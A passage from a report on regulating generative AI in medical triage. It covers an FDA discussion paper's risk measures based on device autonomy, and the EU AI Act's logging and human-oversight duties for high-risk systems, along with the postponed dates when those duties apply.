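FDA may change its approach to these models. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the paper received hundreds of comments. According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), the paper measures risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. By the first measure, a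 tool call that automatically moves a patient down the queue is riskier than the same call shown to a nurse who makes the decision.

### EU rules on logs and human oversight

The EU AI Act treats emergency patient triage systems and many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. These systems must log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The people overseeing them must be able to interpret their output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

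These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

A hospital could meet the Act's logging duty with either tool calls or plain text, because the Act doesn't prescribe an answer format. But a log that held only "Urgent Primary Care" would give the person overseeing the system very little to interpret.
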